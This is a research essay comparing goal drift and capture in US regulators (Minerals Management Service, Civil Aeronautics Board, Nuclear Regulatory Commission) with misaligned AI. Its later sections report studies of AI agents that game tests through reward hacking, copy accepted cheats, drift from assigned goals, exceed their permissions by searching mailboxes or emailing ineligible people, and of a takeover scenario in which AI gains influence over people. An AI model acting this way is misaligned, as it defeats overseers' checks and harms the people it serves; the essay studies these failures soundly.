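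These figures could be wrong in either direction. Agencies seldom say which clause of a statute they are relying on, so a rule written under a permissive clause can be counted as required by another clause of the same statute. But about 6 per cent of proposed rules cited no statute at all, and the study leaves out anything the department did without a formal public comment period. It also doesn't assess whether the rules did what Congress wanted.

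In 27 cases, Congress ordered a rule and the department apparently issued none. Yackee and Yackee doubt that a staff shortage explains this, because the department kept issuing optional rules while some of the orders waited for 20 years or more. This pattern is the strongest sign in the data that officials preferred their own priorities, but it doesn't rule out a shortage, since an optional rule might take a few weeks to write and an ordered one several years. In the study's statistical model, each extra rule that the department proposed in the year a statute passed reduced the odds of a rule under that statute by about 4 per cent, as one would expect if the staff were overworked.

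The department may also have been obeying a later Congress that did not want the rule, a possibility Yackee and Yackee could not test. They did find that Congress rarely pressed the department with deadlines, which appeared in only 7 per cent of the statutes and in none before 1967. Deadlines seem to have made a rule more likely. In one version of the model, they raised the estimated chance of a rule from 39 to 60 per cent, although the effect was only weakly significant.

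An agency may fail to write a rule it was ordered to write because of slack, overwork or bureaucratic drift. This failure is poor evidence of goal drift, because the agency may never have shared the goal.

### Rules that nobody ordered

An agency can also write rules that Congress didn't ask for. Jones-Young (2019), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 160 rules that the Federal Railroad Administration, the main safety regulator for American railways, issued between 1980 and 2015. Discretionary rules, meaning those that no statute had called for, made up 54 per cent of the total and 42.9 per cent of the changes in the text of the regulations, measured in words.

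Jones-Young then read the official explanation of each discretionary rule to see who had asked for it.

| Apparent origin of the discretionary rule | Share of discretionary text |
|---|---|
| Congress, for example through an audit or a request for a study | 28.4% |
| An order from the president or the agency's head | 10.9% |
| A petition from railways or unions | 8.5% |
| Negotiation in the agency's advisory committee | 20.2% |
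| Corrections after someone objected to a finished rule | 5.3% |
| Housekeeping, such as adjustments for inflation | 1.4% |
| No visible request | 25.3% |

The advisory committee is hard to classify because railways and unions hold about two-thirds of the seats, but the agency decides what the committee discusses. If all of the committee's rules were the officials' idea, the officials' share of discretionary text would rise from 25.3 to 45.5 per cent, or about a fifth of all the changes in the regulations. Jones-Young treats this as an upper limit. The head of the agency, a political appointee, can ask for a rule in a meeting without leaving any trace in the published explanation. The amount of discretionary rule-making did vary from one head to the next.

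None of this makes the unrequested rules drift. In 1970 Congress gave the agency power to make whatever rules were necessary in every area of railway safety, presumably because legislators could not foresee which parts of a train would fail. An official who notices several cracked wheels and drafts a rule about them is doing what Congress hoped for. The official departs from the mandate only if the rule serves a purpose other than safety.

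Jones-Young argues that officials also write rules because a finished rule helps them win promotion, and concludes that agencies probably regulate too much. Niskanen made a similar prediction about budgets. But the data show only who asked for a rule, not whether it was worth having. A better test would compare unrequested rules with ordered ones by the accidents they prevented and the costs they imposed.

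In the study, the discretionary share of the text, averaged over several years, stayed near 40 per cent throughout the period. It should have risen if officials had become more inclined to pursue projects of their own. The purpose of the rules could still have changed while the share held steady, and counting words cannot detect such a change.

### What officials say guides them

Officials might be able to explain their purposes themselves. *Working with Statutes* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2025) draws on 39 interviews with political appointees and career civil servants from 11 American agencies, including the EPA and the mine safety regulator. The interviews took place between July 2016 and May 2018.

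The officials said they took statutes seriously as limits. One appointee arrived convinced that the agency had the power to carry out a particular plan, but dropped it after looking into the statute. Still, officials often started with something they wanted to do and looked for words that would allow it, and they seldom described searching for a statute's one true meaning. In one agency, staff noticed a term that nobody had used for 40 years and wondered what they could do with it. Many officials left the reading to lawyers. A subject expert admitted, "I never read the Act", and another official reported colleagues' complaints that "the darn lawyers are slowing us down".

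By these accounts, a simple idea of the agency's purpose held its work together. Mine safety officials talked about protecting miners. An official at another agency said colleagues judged their success by whether the air was cleaner, not by whether some company had higher profits. New appointees brought their own plans, but Bernstein and Rodríguez think these usually became part of the agency's mission instead of replacing it. They conclude that officials are more loyal to the statute and the programme that has developed around it than to Congress or the president.

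If that is right, an agency has some protection against sudden changes of purpose, but not necessarily against slow ones. Bernstein and Rodríguez say that an agency's mission evolves. Their example is the aviation regulator, which had designed its procedures for aircraft with people in them and then had to deal with drones. Most legislators would probably accept that as the same job in new circumstances. But officials whose aims had shifted much further would also call their new aims the mission. Merton thought that people who come to value rules for their own sake usually don't notice the change. If so, interviewing them will not reveal it.

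The sample also makes a favourable picture more likely. Bernstein and Rodríguez found most of their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and most of the appointees had served under President Obama. At one agency, several people responded to an invitation, but most withdrew after a senior official forbade staff to take part. Bernstein and Rodríguez recognise that people who agree to an interview may be unusually reflective and may want to look good, so they mainly asked officials what they did, not what they believed. They also have a position to defend, because they oppose the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges need no longer accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

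For these reasons, the unflattering remarks deserve the most weight. One official recalled that for one rule the staff only wanted "enough stuff that looked like there was some meat on the bones". But an interview can't show how often this happens, or whether officials who talk about clean air make decisions that reduce pollution. Researchers could learn more by asking officials how they would decide a realistic case, then comparing the answers with their agency's decisions in similar cases.

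### The Minerals Management Service before the Gulf oil spill

An agency's history can show what came first and who wanted it better than a count of rules or an interview can. Critics have accused one American regulator of neglecting safety, another of protecting an industry from competition and a third of being too cautious. In each case, it matters what the agency's mandate was, whether its behaviour changed over time, who asked for any change, and whether anything outside the agency's own records confirms the accusation.

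In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service in the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and policed safety. Many people thought these jobs were incompatible, because strict safety rules slow drilling and so reduce revenue. The agency could also cover part of its budget with income from leases. About a month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided, and by October 2011 three separate bodies had replaced it.

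Two reports by the department's inspector general gave evidence that the agency was unhealthily close to the industry. The first, in 2008, said that staff who handled royalties paid in oil had accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies. The second, in 2010, described hunting and fishing trips and sports tickets at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, one of five that oversaw operations in the Gulf. An employee there explained that most of the inspectors had once worked for the oil companies and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

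This misconduct is hard to connect with the disaster. The royalty staff did not inspect rigs, and the gifts at Lake Charles stopped in 2007, three years before the explosion. The reports document some industry action but do not show that it shifted safety policy, as Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires.

The claim about conflicting missions also has problems, which Carrigan (2012) shows in *Structured to Fail?* by going back to the agency's creation in 1982. Before then, one bureau in the department sold offshore leases while another supervised the wells and collected the money. The two argued about who was responsible for what, applications piled up, and oil companies removed oil without reporting it. A government commission estimated that failures in collecting royalties were costing several hundred million dollars a year. A congressional committee supported creating the combined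 agency that commentators would blame in 2010, because dividing the work had led to neglect, duplication and turf wars.

Carrigan also compared a wide range of federal agencies, using the White House budget office's ratings of how well programmes met their goals. Regulators that also had other kinds of work scored worse on average. But a government may combine jobs because they are difficult and depend on each other, and difficult jobs go wrong more often whoever does them. Splitting up such an agency could leave each part with an equally hard task and less of the information it needed. Carrigan therefore concludes that a combined agency can perform worse than the average regulator and still do better than two separate ones would. A later book (Carrigan 2017) defends the same conclusion.

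The ratings have a weakness as evidence because they measure success against official goals rather than an independent measure such as accidents. They can't show whether the Minerals Management Service would have been safer if it had been split earlier. But Carrigan's history shows that a reformer has to consider the drawbacks of separation as well as the conflict it removes.

Timing is another reason to doubt that the agency drifted because its missions conflicted. It had the same combination of missions for 28 years, which could have raised the risk of an accident throughout but would not by itself explain a change in the agency's aims. Politicians' wishes did change. In 2008 President Bush lifted a presidential ban on drilling in many coastal waters, and three weeks before the explosion President Obama proposed opening new areas. Carrigan argues that political and public preferences help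 set a regulator's priorities, even where its missions conflict. If the agency was easy on oil companies because two presidents and much of the public wanted more oil, political redirection is a better description than drift.

### The board that protected airlines and then let them compete

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress set up the system in 1938, when airlines were complaining of ruinous competition, and told the regulator to promote air transport and to allow the competition needed for its sound development. The board gave much more weight to the first goal. A Senate subcommittee reported in the 1970s that the board had received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974, and had granted none.

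Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control, so their fares provide a good independent measure of what this cost. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as one from Boston to Washington, which is only slightly farther. Better weather and busier routes may explain some of the difference, but it was too large for them to be a convincing explanation of all of it.

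High fares did not make the airlines especially rich. They couldn't compete on price, so they offered more flights and better meals, and flew with about half their seats empty. If the airlines had obtained regulation for their own benefit, as Stigler's theory suggests, they would surely have wanted more profitable rules. Carpenter and Moss also found too little evidence that the airlines' influence caused the board's policy.

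It is also unclear whether protecting airlines was a departure from the board's original purpose. The board began by giving the existing airlines permanent rights to their routes, and it was still protecting them nearly 40 years later. It became stricter in the early 1970s, when it almost stopped awarding new routes, but that was a more extreme version of an old policy. Passengers had good reason to complain about the mandate, or about how the board balanced the mandate's two parts, but those complaints are not about goal drift.

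The board's aims changed most in its last years. In 1975 a group of its staff recommended phasing out the controls on fares and entry. The board's chairman, John Robson, started to loosen them, and his successor, the economist Alfred Kahn, went much further, approving discount fares and making it easier for airlines to enter new routes. Kahn also urged Congress to end the controls, although most of the large airlines opposed this at first. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

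Officials who wanted the largest possible budget would not have campaigned to abolish their own agency's work, and a thoroughly captured board would not have defied most of the industry. But Robson and Kahn were temporary heads with careers elsewhere, and Ford and Carter, who appointed them, both favoured reform. The staff report is more surprising because the staff had more to lose.

Under Alfred Kahn, the Civil Aeronautics Board moved away from the aims it had pursued for decades, even before Congress changed the statute. Judged only by the change in aims, this was the clearest drift in the board's history, but it was mainly political redirection, and most economists think passengers benefited. A change in an agency's aims is therefore not enough to show that something has gone wrong.

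### Was the nuclear regulator too cautious?

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and critics complained that its safety programme was too weak. Carrigan recounts that Congress split the agency in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development of nuclear energy to another body. If conflicting missions were the main cause of bad regulation, this separation should have worked well.

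Critics later made the opposite complaint, that the commission has made reactors nearly impossible to build. Some of their opponents would like to use it as a model for regulating AI. By the critics' count, the first reactor to go from application to operation under the commission was the third unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent about $500 million preparing a design for approval. The commission's incentives make the charge plausible. The public would blame it for an accident, but hardly anyone notices a reactor that a company decides not to build, or the illness caused by a coal plant that runs in its place.

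Defenders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reply that the market for reactors collapsed for other reasons. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s and borrowing became expensive. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 through 1979, including those ordered before the commission opened in January 1975. In the 2010s the commission licensed new reactors in Florida, South Carolina, Virginia and Michigan, and the companies shelved them anyway. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the worst delays and cost overruns came during construction, after the commission had approved the project.

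The commission has not always been strict. In 2001 it allowed the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to postpone an inspection, and a few months later workers discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that a desire to save the owner money had influenced the decision. An agency can be both slow to approve new designs and lenient towards old plants, because closing a plant has an immediate cost that its owner will complain about.

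It is hard to tell which side is right, because neither has a good independent measure. Serious accidents are so rare that a safe record is compatible with rules that are much too strict, about right or slightly too lax. Approval times don't show whether the extra months made a reactor safer. The commission's caution is also weak evidence of drift, because Congress deliberately gave it no duty to promote nuclear power, and its behavior was consistent with that for 50 years.

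Congress changed its position in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The commission adopted a new version in January 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk, and to revise its regulations completely, with final rules due by November 2026. He dismissed one commissioner that June. In December 2025, the commission's staff finished the safety review of a reactor planned in Wyoming, months ahead of the original schedule.

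Political redirection therefore explains the faster reviews better than capture does, although an industry can also lobby for orders. Like the FDA's deadlines, the 18-month limit may lead staff to skip checks to save time. The number of unexpected shutdowns at newly approved reactors would be a helpful measure, because a plant can't easily hide them from the grid operator. Those figures won't exist until companies have built the reactors and run them for several years.

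### Why histories are mostly about failures

People rarely write the history of a regulator that did its job. Carrigan began with three agencies that had just been through a disaster: the Minerals Management Service, the Federal Reserve after the financial crisis, and Japan's nuclear regulator after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown. In all three cases, commentators blamed the agency's conflicting jobs. The cases are weak evidence for that explanation without knowing how many other agencies had conflicting jobs and no disaster.

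Suppose 60 out of 100 regulators have conflicting missions, and every regulator has a 5 per cent chance of a disaster whatever its structure. On average there will be five disasters, three of them at agencies with conflicting missions. Investigators will find the conflict in those three cases and probably blame it, even though it made no difference. They could discover the mistake by also looking at the 57 agencies that had conflicting missions and no disaster, but nobody is investigating those agencies.

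Disasters also affect what investigators look for. After the spill, the fishing trips at Lake Charles became national news. Inspectors in other industries may have gone on similar trips with the companies they inspected, but without an accident, investigators had little reason to search their records. Excessive caution produces no single event that would start an inquiry, so case histories may make regulators as a group look more lenient than they are.

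Case histories can show how common drift is only if researchers choose the agencies before they know the outcomes. They could, for example, list every regulator that a government founded in a particular decade, pick ten at random and search the same kinds of records for each, though this would be slow. Carrigan's comparison of ratings across many agencies avoids part of the problem, but a rating covers only a short period and doesn't show what an agency was like 30 years earlier.

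## What agencies can show about misaligned AI systems

Nobody has watched a highly capable AI system run a city for ten years, but researchers have studied city governments that chased a number for that long. Whether those governments tell us anything about AI depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Agencies are optimizers in a relevant sense.
2. They pursue something other than their mandate.
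3. They do so because of a mechanism that AI training shares.
4. Stronger optimization makes the problem worse.

If all four premises are true, we should expect AI systems trained on imperfect measures to fail the way agencies do, and more powerful systems to fail worse. If any premise is false, the argument doesn't hold, though AI systems could still go wrong for other reasons.

### Which agencies behave like optimizers

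Chinese city governments resemble AI systems trained on a score fairly closely, because their leaders' hopes of promotion affected how they dealt with pollution monitors. English hospitals in the early 2000s are also similar, since a chief executive could lose the job over a missed target. National regulators are less similar. No score determined whether members of the Civil Aeronautics Board were promoted or dismissed, and the board's aims changed most when presidents appointed chairmen with different ideas.

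Even a Chinese city government gets little feedback compared with a machine learning model in training. A city leader may wait years to learn whether they will be promoted, whereas a training process can adjust a model many thousands of times in a few weeks. Training will probably find loopholes that officials would never come across, so evidence from agencies may understate how much gaming to expect from AI.

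The evidence that agencies pursue something other than their mandate is strongest for offices where a lot depends on a numerical measure. There is much less evidence that an agency's aims changed for the worse without an order from above, and California's workplace inspectors reduced injuries, as their mandate requires. The evidence therefore supports a narrower premise, that offices tend to game a proxy measure when the stakes attached to it are high. This can support a prediction that AI systems will game their measures, but not that their aims will change over time.

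### Proxy failure as a general theory

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for rat tails. Some people bred rats, and others seem to have cut off the tails and let the rats go. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) use this story in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* to introduce "proxy failure", a mechanism they think governments share with machine learning, evolution and the brain.

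They argue that a pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. First, whoever or whatever scores higher on the proxy must get more of something, such as money or offspring. Second, there must be ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. A complicated system nearly always has some, and they often take less work, as cutting off a rat's tail does compared with clearing a sewer of rats.

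Goal drift can happen without anyone intending it. The brain, for example, uses dopamine as a rough signal of what is worth doing, and an addictive drug raises that signal without providing the benefit. If John and colleagues are right, agencies and AI training can share a mechanism even though only the officials know what they are doing. Their examples include both Merton's displacement of goals and AI systems that tamper with their own reward.

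The pressure doesn't always lead to failure. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that it is hard to raise one without the other, which may be why the four-hour rule in English emergency departments saved lives. Others inflate but stay informative, as when every pupil's grades rise and the best pupils still get the highest ones. The body that sets the measure may also be under pressure. A company that rewards the wrong thing can go bankrupt, but some public institutions face no such check, and John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest there. That would make agencies a poor guide to AI companies, which can lose customers if their models cheat, though only when customers notice the cheating.

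The theory's weakness is that it is hard to refute. If a proxy diverges from its goal, that is taken to confirm the pressure, and if it doesn't, something is assumed to have held the pressure back. John and colleagues also chose most of their examples because the proxy had failed, and they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that more complicated systems fail more often. A more useful theory would predict which proxies will fail.

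### A proxy that leaves something out

A mathematical model from 2020 comes closer to doing that. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by *L* attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The principal can't write down everything it cares about, so it gives the AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until it can't increase the objective any further.

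Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts out diverse and healthy but earns little.

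| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped. True utility peaks at the midway point, but the proxy can still rise, so the system keeps raising it and leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

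Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes. Their main theorem gives conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum, and the feasible states that are better than any given level must form a compact set. The second condition roughly means that if you keep changing the world in one direction, you will eventually reach a state that is either impossible or bad.

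The result resembles the behaviour of Holmstrom and Milgrom's inspector, who moves every available hour to the task that earns a bonus. It applies better to AI training because it doesn't depend on wages, tiredness or anything the agent wanted beforehand. However, it assumes that the optimizer never stops early. A hospital that has met a 98 per cent target has little reason to aim for 100, so a target with a threshold may do less damage than an objective that a system keeps trying to raise.

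In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the main theorem. The first uses an imagined world with two valuable features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them so that 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true utility if the world started with 3 units of each, but raises it slightly if the world started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether optimizing the proxy will do harm. The second objection is that the condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

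Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy must then make things worse. The condition helps explain why some government targets did good. When English patients were waiting 18 months for treatment, hospitals could give up a fair amount of something else and still leave patients better off. The same target is more dangerous for a service that already works well.

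These results describe where optimization ends up but not how soon, and they leave out uncertainty and strategic behaviour. Neth considers them a first step. They also cover only proxies that omit something, so they don't directly describe a county whose monitor runs one day in six.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the principal could keep revising the objective to mention whatever currently matters most. They show this works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. Neth objects that it also requires measuring every feature and how much each one matters, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's more modest alternative is to stop optimizing when things get worse. This requires only knowing whether they are, but even that can be hard. Congress took seven years to tighten the procedures it had given the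 Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. That delay may be tolerable for an agency that changes slowly, but it would be far too long for an AI system that changes things in a week.

### Where officials and AI systems differ

Officials arrive at an agency with their own interests and consciences, and the agency's incentives have to compete with both. A mine inspector, for example, may want a bigger house and may also have a cousin who works underground. Training, by contrast, forms whatever objectives a model has, so a bad proxy can shape the objectives themselves. A new model therefore lacks both the private interests that can corrupt an official and the independent conscience that can lead one to resist a bad measure.

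This contrast is less sharp once a company deploys a trained model, because the model brings dispositions from training to each new job, much as a new recruit brings opinions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents, AI systems that write software over many steps, under instructions that conflicted with other values. According to Voroshilov's summary in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), the agents tended to abandon instructions that opposed values they held strongly, but resisted pressure to act against those values.

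Agencies also have several principals, and can drift within the range over which those principals disagree. A model may answer to its developer, the business that deploys it and the person using it, but the developer can usually retrain it without the others' agreement. Disagreement among principals should therefore protect a drifting model less than it protects a drifting agency.

Vague instructions cause trouble for both agencies and AI systems. Voroshilov simulated a small asset manager in Hong Kong, where an AI agent emailed quarterly reports to clients while a manager kept pressing it to reach more people. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions specified who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they described its job only as helping with client communications and reporting. Only 14 people were eligible, but in one run the agent contacted 220. The law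 was the same in both conditions, and no message gave the agent permission to ignore it.

These results come from a single model, so the rates may not apply to others. Voroshilov also found that even with clear instructions, the agent searched for ineligible people in every run but usually didn't email them, so counting only the emails would have missed how close it came to contacting them.

Agencies also change more slowly and less evenly than AI systems. Regional offices have different managers and habits, so one may resist a bad practice that another adopts. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same flaw, and replace them overnight. Because the copies are identical, researchers can start them from the same point and change one thing at a time.

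### When a means becomes an end

Merton's officials came to value rules they had learned as a means to something else. AI researchers worry about a similar change in AI systems, called intrinsification. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system adopting an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective, and takes the term from earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues. Training might cause this if making money usually comes just before a reward. It may then strengthen whatever inclines the model to make money, and that inclination could persist where money no longer helps.

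Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent had a final goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had instructions to pursue profit first and switch back when the fund reached a certain size. This is much like replacing an agency's measure to see which officials carry on with the old routine. The four models tested, all from 2024, drifted more after pursuing the temporary goal for longer.

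*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and the two goals reversed. The newer models consistently detected when the temporary phase had ended, and most then kept fairly close to the final goal. They did worse when they took over a simulation that an older model, GPT-4o mini, had been running. After a long temporary phase, most bought the right shares with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

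In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A version of the same Claude model that reasoned before acting usually switched to the new goal.

This drift looks like Merton's displacement of goals, but the cause may be shallower. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text the model had already seen. If this repetition explains the drift, restarting the model without the old text should remove it. Merton's officials carried their habits from one case to the next because their careers had changed what they cared about.

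A closer parallel would be training that changes the model itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes earlier work by Anthropic in which models learned during training to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated ones. Learning to game a measure apparently changed the models' behaviour more broadly. The pollution studies did not test whether officials who gamed a monitor also became less honest in other work.

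### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Offices can also learn bad habits from one another. That might explain why suspicious gaps in American pollution records clustered in certain areas, but it would be hard to find out whether any monitoring staff copied a colleague. Vaid (2026) was able to test this kind of copying directly with AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is the usual term in AI research for specification gaming by a system trying to score well.

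Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so a correct solution would always fail. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, and forbade code written specially to pass a test. In the main experiments, which used the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated by writing such code. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see one another's earlier code, along with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

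The label was part of the reason for the copying, which fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even without seeing a cheat, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 in a team with an empty record and no such sentence. Some agents may have taken the sentence as a statement of what the principal really wanted. If so, they were badly resolving a conflict in their instructions, not simply defying them.

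The agents also learned how to cheat from the example. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A regulator who publishes details of a fraud to condemn it similarly risks teaching others how to commit it.

Vaid's model had fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its behaviour changed with the situation, not through further training. Gujarat's auditors were similar, since the same firm reported honestly or dishonestly depending on who paid it. The effect of one problem on the model carried over somewhat to the next. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent.

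Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so these rates are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use. Cheating can also start without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how fraudulent proofs entered a shared library because the platform automatically saved whatever its checker accepted.

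### Does stronger optimization make things worse?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which AI makes easily measured goals easier to pursue, while progress on goals that are hard to measure lags behind. In this scenario, law enforcement reduces complaints and creates a false sense of security, companies manipulate their customers, and people gradually lose control. Some AI systems also start seeking influence, and may eventually use it against people.

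The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit what economists know about principals and agents. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet predict only modest losses for the principal. Hanson knows of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch would probably do better with more capable advisers.

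Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that advisers have often deposed young monarchs. For example, Richard III was the protector of the young Edward V of England, but took the throne from him and probably had him killed. Armstrong thinks economic models predict modest losses because they assume that courts and rivals will punish a treacherous agent, an assumption that may not hold for a powerful AI system. The examples show that an agent can destroy its principal, but they don't show that a gap in ability makes this more likely. To show that, we would need to know whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult ones.

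Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and concluded that agency theory neither supports nor refutes Christiano. His scenario doesn't require AI agents to take unusually large gains from each task, because ordinary gains could add up to a great deal of influence. The theory also offers little insight into accidents. In most models, the principal knows every action available to the agent, whereas people fear that an AI system will do something nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Hanson replied that one can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that people who think AI is a special case should have to show why.

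A model in which the principal foresees everything can't be evidence that surprises will be mild, though Hanson is right that unrealistic assumptions don't make a theory useless. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about using the theory. They point out that when one AI system delegates work to others, the supervisor can't see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers. The theory was built for this kind of hidden information, and it can help design checks for known risks even if it can't predict unknown ones.

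"Stronger optimization" could mean more pressure on the proxy or a more able agent. In agencies, more pressure clearly increased gaming, as in the American counties close to failing the air standard. But more able staff seemed to do better work, at least among bank examiners and SEC lawyers.

Studies of AI agree fairly well about the effects of optimization pressure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training models directly on a visible reward raised that reward but did not improve hidden measures of safety, and sometimes made them worse. Studies disagree about the effects of ability. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could finish within their permissions, but that also offered a tempting shortcut outside them, such as searching a manager's mailbox for material for an email. The models that completed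 the most tasks exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, while the Llama models, which completed far fewer, did so in under 18 per cent.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They asked coding agents to build programs as large as an operating system and compared scores on tests the agents could see with scores on hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models but much larger on bigger projects, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably remove it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that larger models exploited a flawed reward less, but even the largest sometimes still did so after the researchers improved the reward.

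Both kinds of test partly measure ability rather than honesty. A weak model may stay within its permissions because it never gets far enough to overstep them, as Cao and colleagues recognise. It may also fail hidden tests because it can't make the parts of a large program work together, which is incompetence rather than gaming. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that every model can complete honestly and could also cheat on.

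Training may matter as much as capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its permissions in 57 per cent of Cao and colleagues' runs, but Claude Opus 5.5, a later model from the same company, never copied a cheat in Vaid's runs. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the second result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more capable models cheat more.

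## The bodies that oversee AI

Developers decide how to train an AI system, and in the United States and Britain they mostly also decide which outsiders may test it before release. Both governments have small technical bodies that test models with developers' agreement, while the European Union's regulator has legal powers over developers. All three bodies are about three years old, so it is too early to look for the slow displacement of goals that Merton described. But politicians have already changed the purpose of two of them, and research on older agencies suggests where to expect further trouble.

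### An American centre with three names

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, set up the AI Safety Institute on President Biden's orders. The institute's May 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its new duties. The centre was to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also had to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad, while protecting individual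 rights was no longer among its stated duties.

The centre's third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is the title of a NIST web page. The page repeats the centre's 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so only the first renaming changed those duties.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. The head of NIST has run the centre since then.

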